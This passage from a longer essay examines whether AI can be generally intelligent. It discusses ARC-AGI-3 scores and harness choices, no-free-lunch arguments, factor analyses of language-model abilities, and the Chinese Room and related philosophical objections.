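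ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this by making moves.

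The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each completed level, it is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If they needed 10 moves and the AI needs 20, it gets 25% for that level. At 50 moves it would get 4%, and the testers stop the run there. Later levels count for more because the first ones are nearly tutorials.

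| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

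*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 55.5% rather than 53.5% for 2024. The competition entries ran under tight limits on computing power, so their scores understate what the best commercial models could do on the first two tests. Astra may no longer be the best system at these games, since newer models have come out. One of these, Claude Fable 5.2, tops a general index of AI ability, according to the PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

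The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so the average person could score lower than 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for the official scores.

### Buying skill on a test of learning

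A test of learning stops working if developers can train their systems on enough similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened to the first two versions of its ARC test, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, the Foundation cites a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles reach the model as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or which colour each number stands for. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the ARC colour code.

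So part of the rise in scores on the grid puzzles comes from practice, just as Chollet's table could get better at a video game by storing more of the game. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and designed the private ones to differ from the public ones.

Search can also substitute for learning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a map of the screens it had reached and explored it systematically. In the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the program solved a median of 30 levels out of 52 without any training, easily beating the language models of the time. For the full version, the Foundation checked that a million random moves wouldn't complete any level after the first. The scoring also penalizes blind exploration by squaring the ratio of moves, though a clever search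 could still do better than random moves.

### What the harness supplied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two official ARC-AGI-3 scores because the ARC Prize Foundation tested it with two harnesses on the same set of 55 private games.

The argument about harnesses began earlier, when researchers at Duke University built one with a few public games in mind. The Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses mostly reflect their designers' intelligence, and decided to give models no special help in the official test.

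OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official setup was holding models back. After every move, the setup threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also began deleting the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move, with less and less of the history available. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarizes a long record. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

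ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction when the record gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

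| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The same article warns against the widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness.

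By the test of who solves the task, the adaptation behind the 99.9% score belongs to Astra and its harness together, and OpenAI's engineers supplied only a memory. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. It preserves what the model has already worked out, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. The engineers didn't have to solve any of the 55 games to design it, whereas the Duke harness worked on some games and not on others.

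The human testers had a memory too, and a person who forgot everything after each move except a page of notes would also do badly at these games. Nobody would consider that a fair measure of how well the person learns. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, and the shared interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies, so 62.7% is the right number for that comparison. The 99.9% score seems better for judging whether a complete AI system can learn an unfamiliar game.

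ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, that let it write and run code. For the maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to deal with combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the structural change that Kriuk finds missing in large models, although Astra changed its tools and not its network. ARC Prize cautions that the human testers had no such tools.

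However, a high score with a harness doesn't always mean much. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its product, compared with the official score of 30.16%. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't normally verify outside results, and it has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### How efficient the learning was

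In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency in moves to still distinguish humans from AI after AI could finish the games. In March, the Foundation had written that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were "still well outside our reach". The games don't test for major innovations, but these results cast doubt on the claim about efficient adaptation, at least for small puzzles on a screen.

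Counting moves leaves out the money spent. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 a game over 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

More importantly for Chollet's definition, the score counts only the moves made during the test, not what a model did before it. A person who had played ten thousand puzzle games would need few moves to master the next one, and we'd attribute much of that to practice. In Chollet's formula, any similar games in Astra's training would count as priors and reduce its intelligence score. The human testers also had years of experience, some of it no doubt from video games. Without estimates of both Astra's and the testers' prior experience, the result shows that Astra can learn these games in very few moves, but not that it learns more efficiently than a person by Chollet's definition.

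### Claims that AGI has arrived

Soon after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed.

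The society found no generally accepted test of general intelligence. Astra scores well on several of the newer tests, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scores lower on tests of practical computer work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For older proposals such as Turing's imitation game, the society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra has not been directly tested on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

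Some proposed tests are much closer to everyday ideas of adaptability than puzzles on a grid of coloured cells. In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Passing one of these tests wouldn't prove that a system is general, but a system that passed many without special preparation would be hard to describe as narrow.

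The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more powerful internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. If general intelligence belongs to a single system, the two systems' achievements can't simply be added together.

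ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its reasons are the games' narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. A player has to discover the goal, but a designer has already chosen it. In many jobs, part of the work is deciding what would count as a good result, and the answer may change halfway through.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over minutes. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and the Standard harness carries a model's notes forward only until the end of the game. The score doesn't measure whether a model plays its fiftieth game better than its first. Chollet's formula also leaves out learning across tasks, by assuming that each system starts every new task with only its built-in knowledge. He says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning, which is how animals and people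 learn.

This leaves out much of what employers mean by learning. A new bookkeeper finds out in the first month which suppliers send wrong invoices and which manager approves what, and still knows it a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of ability, storing new memories, and GPT-5 scored zero. Astra's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so anything it learns in use lasts only if its harness keeps it in notes and summaries.

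Those notes may be enough. To test this directly, researchers could give a system the same job for several months, change some of the rules along the way, and forbid its engineers to intervene. They would measure how quickly the system's mistakes declined, whether it could apply old lessons to new problems, and whether learning one thing made it worse at another. They would also need to compare it with people doing the same job, because people forget things too.

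## The view that no intelligence is general

Both views so far treat people as the standard example of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are instead specialists who can't see the limits of their own specialty. If so, a calculator and a person have different specialties but neither is general, and AGI is a confused goal.

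### The limits of human ability

Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around, handling objects and understanding what they see. These tasks feel easy to people but are harder for machines than chess, which feels difficult to people. Goldfeder and colleagues take this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, as a sign that people misjudge how general they are, because the tasks they evolved to do don't feel like special skills.

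Chess is also Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of how far human learning can go. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best player ever, yet computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals do things that people can't do well at all, such as echolocation.

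This is a good argument that people can't become excellent at everything. But it doesn't show that they lack general intelligence in the sense used by Chen and colleagues or by Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't require mastery of everything. A general store doesn't sell everything either, but it is still different from a shop that sells only shoes. Goldfeder and colleagues say that an average educated adult can do a wide range of tasks, but they don't think this deserves the word "general".

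### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the four researchers behind the paper, has put the same view more bluntly. He said on a podcast, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He also said that people "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

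Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kind of problems it learns from, but said that brains, and the large neural networks behind today's chatbots, are approximately Turing machines. In theory, a general system of this type could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed what was impressive about chess. People invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

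Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they aren't confusing the two, because people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't find obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The number of possible problems grows very fast. A rule that takes the answers to three yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or no must cover 8 combinations of answers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. With ten questions there are 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with over 300 digits.

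Neither of these arguments proves much. Being able to run any program, as even a laptop with an empty disk can, is very different from being able to find the right one. As for the opposing argument, nearly all of those 2¹⁰²⁴ rules are lists of random answers with no pattern to discover, so a person who can't learn them isn't missing anything useful. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is better, because it concerns what people have done with their ability to learn. They took up thousands of activities that evolution never prepared them for. They may do many of them badly compared with a machine, but doing many things adequately is what most people mean by being general.

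### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. As an illustration, a bus that is either on time or late on each of three days, Monday to Wednesday, can follow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Two prediction rules use the results from Monday and Tuesday to predict Wednesday's. Copycat predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and Contrarian predicts the opposite.

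| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Copycat | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on time | on time | on time | right | wrong |
| on time | on time | late | wrong | right |
| on time | late | on time | wrong | right |
| on time | late | late | right | wrong |
| late | on time | on time | right | wrong |
| late | on time | late | wrong | right |
| late | late | on time | wrong | right |
| late | late | late | right | wrong |

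Both rules are right four times out of eight. No rule can do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, the bus is on time on Wednesday in one of the two remaining patterns and late in the other.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general version. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen, and for any new input, they split equally among the k answers. If every function is equally likely, the answers the learner has seen don't help it predict the new one. In the bus example, n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, so two functions fit, and they disagree about Wednesday.

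Ebtekar and colleagues show that people can't escape this problem by trusting ways of learning that have worked well before, because learning which methods work is also a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed answer to each of 19 possible inputs. Every day one input comes up, and only the creatures with the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have the right answers to those three inputs. But if the population started with every possible set of answers in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of them will survive a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

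### Why real problems are different

The theorem depends on averaging over every possible function, but real-world problems aren't spread evenly across those functions. For example, buses that were late on Monday and Tuesday because of roadworks are more likely to be late on Wednesday. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, makes this point in reply to people who use the theorem to argue that fully general intelligence is impossible.

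Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether different real problems have something in common that one learner could use. Like Legg and Hutter, they count data as simpler when a shorter program can produce it. Real data compresses well, unlike almost all randomly chosen data. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for recognizing photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels, although the images had no visual structure. GPT-3, an early language model, was biased toward number sequences that short formulas can generate, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Even language models with random weights had some bias toward simple sequences.

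So a single bias towards simplicity seems to help with many unrelated problems. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but they ask what counts as simple and why anyone should expect the bias to keep working. They propose favouring predictors that a short program can produce using all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data, such as next year's sports results. Their ideal learner can't be computed, so it is a standard for judging real systems rather than a design for one.

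The theorem applies to specialists too, which matters more for the argument about specialization. Averaged over all possible games, a chess engine does no better than a random player, and averaged over all possible rules for how proteins fold, a protein model does no better than guessing. Both depend on the world having some structure. The theorem doesn't determine whether that structure is different for every task or shared by many. A specialist may well do better than a general system at its own task, but we have to look at actual systems to show that.

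Goldfeder and colleagues also give a version of the argument that doesn't need the theorem. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it to learn a few tasks or spread it over infinitely many, in which case the amount for each task approaches zero. This argument is decisive only if every task has to be learned from scratch. Someone who learns to carry can add any two numbers, so learning to do infinitely many sums takes no more energy than learning to do a few dozen. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they point out that it can also hurt when tasks compete for room in the same network, which researchers call "negative transfer".

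### A different goal for AI

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, a good definition of the goal of AI research has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They argue that the existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these requirements:

- Legg and Hutter's measure isn't feasible, because no finite system could do well in all computable environments.
- Hendrycks and colleagues' definition isn't consistent, because it calls a system general for matching humans, who aren't general.
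- OpenAI's definition isn't consistent either, because it covers only economically valuable work. It is also impossible to assess, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

The objection to Legg and Hutter seems mistaken, because they offer a scale for comparing agents, and a scale can be useful even if nothing could reach the top of it. The complaint about consistency is only as strong as the case for taking "general" to mean "universal". The difficulty of assessment is more serious, since the previous sections showed how much the result can depend on which tasks are included.

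Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark because a system can get much better than people without imitating them.

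This goal is about as ambitious as AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at everything they do would satisfy most of the definitions that SAI is supposed to replace, at least once it had done the learning. The no free lunch theorem is about learning, so it is a problem for SAI too. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only useful tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues could equally say that they count only tasks that educated adults can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open which tasks are useful. Learning speed alone is a doubtful measure because a system with relevant training would pick up a task faster than one without, which is why Chollet included prior knowledge in his formula.

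Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best route to SAI to be a variety of specialized modules, including models that predict how the world will change. They are sceptical of systems that only predict the next piece of text, because small errors accumulate. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a thousand steps all go right only about 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model that checks its work can fix some of its mistakes. Astra's results on long puzzle games would be hard to explain if it couldn't do this.

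### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree that all intelligences are narrow in some ways, but they keep the idea of generality. Like Legg and Hutter, they tie intelligence to achieving goals, and they call it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. They reject the picture of a single scale with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top.

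They think that "human level" is too vague to mark a point on such a scale, and that it changes whenever a machine reaches it. Any total score also depends on how much weight each type of task gets, and very different weights can be about equally plausible. Using humans as the standard doesn't help, because it favours what one species happens to be good at. They ask why apes aren't the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

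Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. AI is the strangest kind yet, since it has a different structure, a different history and goals that its makers chose. They therefore expect it to be superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others, even within one subject. An image classifier may recognize objects reliably under most conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics often treat an error like this as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't see them.

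They likewise conclude that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single failure doesn't show much about general ability, but a pattern of failures could, because it can reveal how the system gets its other answers right. Rejecting a single scale of intelligence also doesn't mean that two systems can never be compared. They say themselves that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so the contrast between a calculator and a person remains. Rejecting a single scale mainly undermines claims such as "this model is 20% more intelligent than a human".

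A single scale loses less information when different abilities are more closely correlated. If systems that are good at one thing are nearly always good at the rest, one number is a reasonable summary of their abilities.

### Whether one ability underlies many

Factor analysis is the usual way to study this. It starts with a table of scores that has a row for each person and a column for each test. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single hidden quantity, called a factor, might account for most of the pattern. The method estimates a number for each test, called a loading, that measures how closely its scores follow the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for.

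For example, if a factor has loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tests, it explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variance in their scores, or about 65% on average. If that factor alone explains why the tests correlate, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so the first two should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the actual correlations are very different from these products, researchers need to add more factors.

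The general factor that Spearman called g typically accounts for around 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores on a varied set of mental tests. Scores on standard tests are consistently positively correlated, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly. Because g leaves about half of the differences unexplained, many people can still have unusual combinations of strengths.

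Researchers have applied the same method to language models, with a row for each model instead of each person. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that this became feasible only once there were enough capable models to compare. That early work covered 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Later studies with more models have found a stronger common factor:

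- *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the differences across 12 tests. One factor alone didn't fit the data well, so the analysis also included a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks.
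- *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models in six areas of creativity. After removing the part that goes with skill at novel reasoning problems, one factor still accounted for 76.8%.

These studies used different methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the studies all suggest that a language model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the others, perhaps more reliably than a person would.

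### What a common factor can hide

That doesn't mean the models have a single general ability. If researchers tested children aged five to fifteen on spelling, sprinting and arithmetic, they would find a strong common factor because older children are better at all three, even though spelling and sprinting depend on different abilities.

Language models also differ in something like age, since some are much larger and have had much more training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the comprehension factor in the study of 29 models had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's number of weights. The square of this is 0.49, which suggests that about half of the variation in comprehension is associated with size. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks, so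 a company with more money and better engineers is likely to improve on all of them at once. Comparing models with the same size and amount of training would show how much of the common factor remains.

There are two other reasons for caution. Factor analysis detects only differences between the systems in the table. Both models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored zero at storing new memories. If every model in a table did the same, that test couldn't correlate with any other, and the analysis would miss the gap. The result also depends on which systems researchers include. A table with calculators, chess engines and protein models would have many rows with one excellent score and failures everywhere else, so the common factor would be much weaker.

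The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, builds the idea of one ability into its method. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

where e is the constant 2.718. With a slope of 1, a model with capability 3 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 27% on one of difficulty 4. A model with capability 2 should score 50% and 12%. The first model is ahead on both, and under this formula it would be ahead on every other benchmark too. If the weaker model actually does better at something, the index treats that as a deviation from the prediction. This is reasonable for following the overall progress of language models, which do tend to improve at many things together. But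 the index can't be evidence that intelligence is one thing, because it assumes that it can be summarized that way.

### Specialists and generalists compared

Whether specialists do better depends on the task. In July 2024, two specialized systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal mathematical language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary language and worked within the time limits for human contestants.

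These models weren't completely general-purpose, since Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on olympiad problems. But they did the whole task, including the reading that people had done for the specialists. General models have since moved on to much harder problems, as Astra's score on FrontierMath shows. In mathematics, generalists have overtaken the specialists of 2024, although they often still use specialized software to check their proofs.

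Language models haven't caught up with chess engines. An engine examines an enormous number of positions before each move, and a language model that writes its moves as text can't search on nearly that scale. If its harness let it run an engine, the two together would play as well as the engine does. But by the test of who solves the task, the engine would be solving it. Nobody would say Carlsen had become a better player because he used an engine on a laptop.

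Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is also still done mainly by specialized models. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their central example because its designers greatly improved predictions by adapting both the network and its training to this one task. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun said the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentioned a hope that more generic ones will come.

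The three cases suggest that generalists do best when a problem is stated in words and solving it takes a long chain of reasoning or knowledge from many areas. Specialists keep their lead when the task never changes, success is easy to measure, and the work is massive search or finding patterns in data very unlike text. Better general models may take over some of these tasks, but in a task like chess they seem to have little to gain by doing the search themselves.

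Goldfeder and colleagues say that one AI is unlikely to match the specialists at both folding proteins and folding laundry, unless it contains specialized parts and sends each task to the right one. That exception is broad, because many language models already send each piece of their input through only some parts of the network, and a harness can add outside programs such as AlphaFold. A laboratory could use a general model to read the literature, choose a protein, run AlphaFold on it and decide from the result what to try next. AlphaFold would predict the protein's shape better than the general model, but it couldn't do the other steps.

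## The view that calculation is never intelligence

Some philosophers think that a machine that only calculates isn't intelligent, no matter how many tasks it can do or learn. On this view, a chatbot is no more intelligent than a pocket calculator, though it is much easier to mistake for something intelligent.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave an early version of this view in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She explained how it could compute a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers, and stressed that it could work on algebraic symbols as well as quantities. But she also wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

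Turing replied in 1950 that the evidence Lovelace had didn't encourage her to expect more of the Analytical Engine. He thought that many doubts about machines come from generalizing too quickly. People have seen thousands of machines, each built for one purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. The Engine was universal, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have done so with enough memory and speed and the right program.

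He added that machines often took him by surprise. He pointed out that someone who knows a fact doesn't immediately know everything that follows from it, though philosophers tend to assume otherwise. But a calculator also surprises people in this sense, since nobody can guess the product of two ten-digit numbers, and this doesn't make the calculator original.

Learning provides a better answer. Lovelace was writing about tasks that people know how to order a machine to perform. Trained networks, such as the one with a neuron that learned to detect carries, often do things that people don't know how to order. A critic could say that everything the network does still comes from its training. Turing responded by asking who can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed a teacher planted.

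Turing also considered an argument from mathematical logic. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Some people conclude that the human mind can do something no computer can. Turing replied that nobody has proved that people don't have such limits. He added that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, because another machine might get it right.

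### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument doesn't depend on finding anything that computers can't do. In 1980 he was responding to supporters' claims that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

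Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and call the symbols he hands out answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the rules as a program does only what he does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

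He later put the argument in more general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a version from 2010, which amounts to this:

1. A program consists only of syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself isn't enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough by itself to produce a mind.

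The first premise fits the adding machine with a tape, whose rules never refer to a number. Few people would deny the second. The room is meant to support the third, since the man in it has all the syntax but none of the meaning. Most critics attack the argument at this point.

Searle believes that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. An artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denies that running a program could provide them. He also denies that computers have even a partial understanding, like his own understanding of German. He thinks people are speaking metaphorically about a tool that serves their own purposes when they say that an adding machine "knows how" to add.

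### Whether the whole room understands

According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be just a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

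This last step doesn't follow, because something can be true of a part without being true of the whole, or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of his neurons is conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, they could still together produce a person who understands only English.

Searle's better objection is that his critics give no independent reason to believe that the system understands. They point to its answers and its program, but the dispute is about whether those are enough. He adds that if input, output and some processing in between were enough, a stomach would have a mind. The critics can reply that a mind requires a particular kind of processing, which a stomach doesn't do, but they still have to explain which kind and why.

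The scale of the example may also mislead people. Suppose a language model does 100 billion multiplications, one per weight, to choose each word or part of a word. A person doing one multiplication per second would need over 3,000 years to choose just one. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what a process of that size could understand. However, Searle could fairly ask why more steps of the same kind should matter.

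### Giving the room a body

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that the "robot reply" draws on causal theories of reference, according to which words get their meaning from causal contact with things. If the man can't connect the Chinese symbol for "hamburger" with hamburgers, the proposed remedy is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that real hamburgers affect which symbols it uses.

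Searle argues first that anyone who gives the robot reply already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, since the reply adds contact with the world. He is right that they have stopped claiming that a program alone is sufficient. He argues second that the addition doesn't help, because the man could sit inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and some of the symbols he handed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know any of this. This second argument has the same weakness as Searle's answer to the systems reply, because it assumes that if the robot understood, the man inside would have to understand too.

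Contact with the world has become a practical question for language models. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on a philosophy blog in early 2026, one reader cites a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked current models for a picture of a possum with several body parts labeled. They drew good possums, but the labels were mostly random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. Another reader replied that this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had added vision to existing language models. This disagreement doesn't affect Searle's argument, since he would say that even a model that labeled the picture perfectly understood nothing.

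### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block, another American philosopher, described an even simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine stores them. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with those words and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any conversation test of that length, but Block thinks the only intelligence involved would be its programmers'. A reader at Leiter Reports uses a lookup table like this to reject Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, which refers only to the tasks a system can do.

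Nobody could build Block's machine, and a bigger version of the earlier addition table helps to show why. There are 10⁸ numbers with up to eight digits, so a table with an entry for every pair would need

10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ entries

At four bytes per answer, the full table would take up 40 million gigabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But the method children learn at school needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry from the previous column. Those 200 entries work for numbers of any length, while the full table becomes 100 times bigger with each digit added to both numbers.

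Conversation is far worse. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

A hundred words is less than a minute of talk. Most hundred-word sequences are nonsense, and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. But a judge can type nonsense, so if half the words are the judge's, the machine's table of replies must still cover 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

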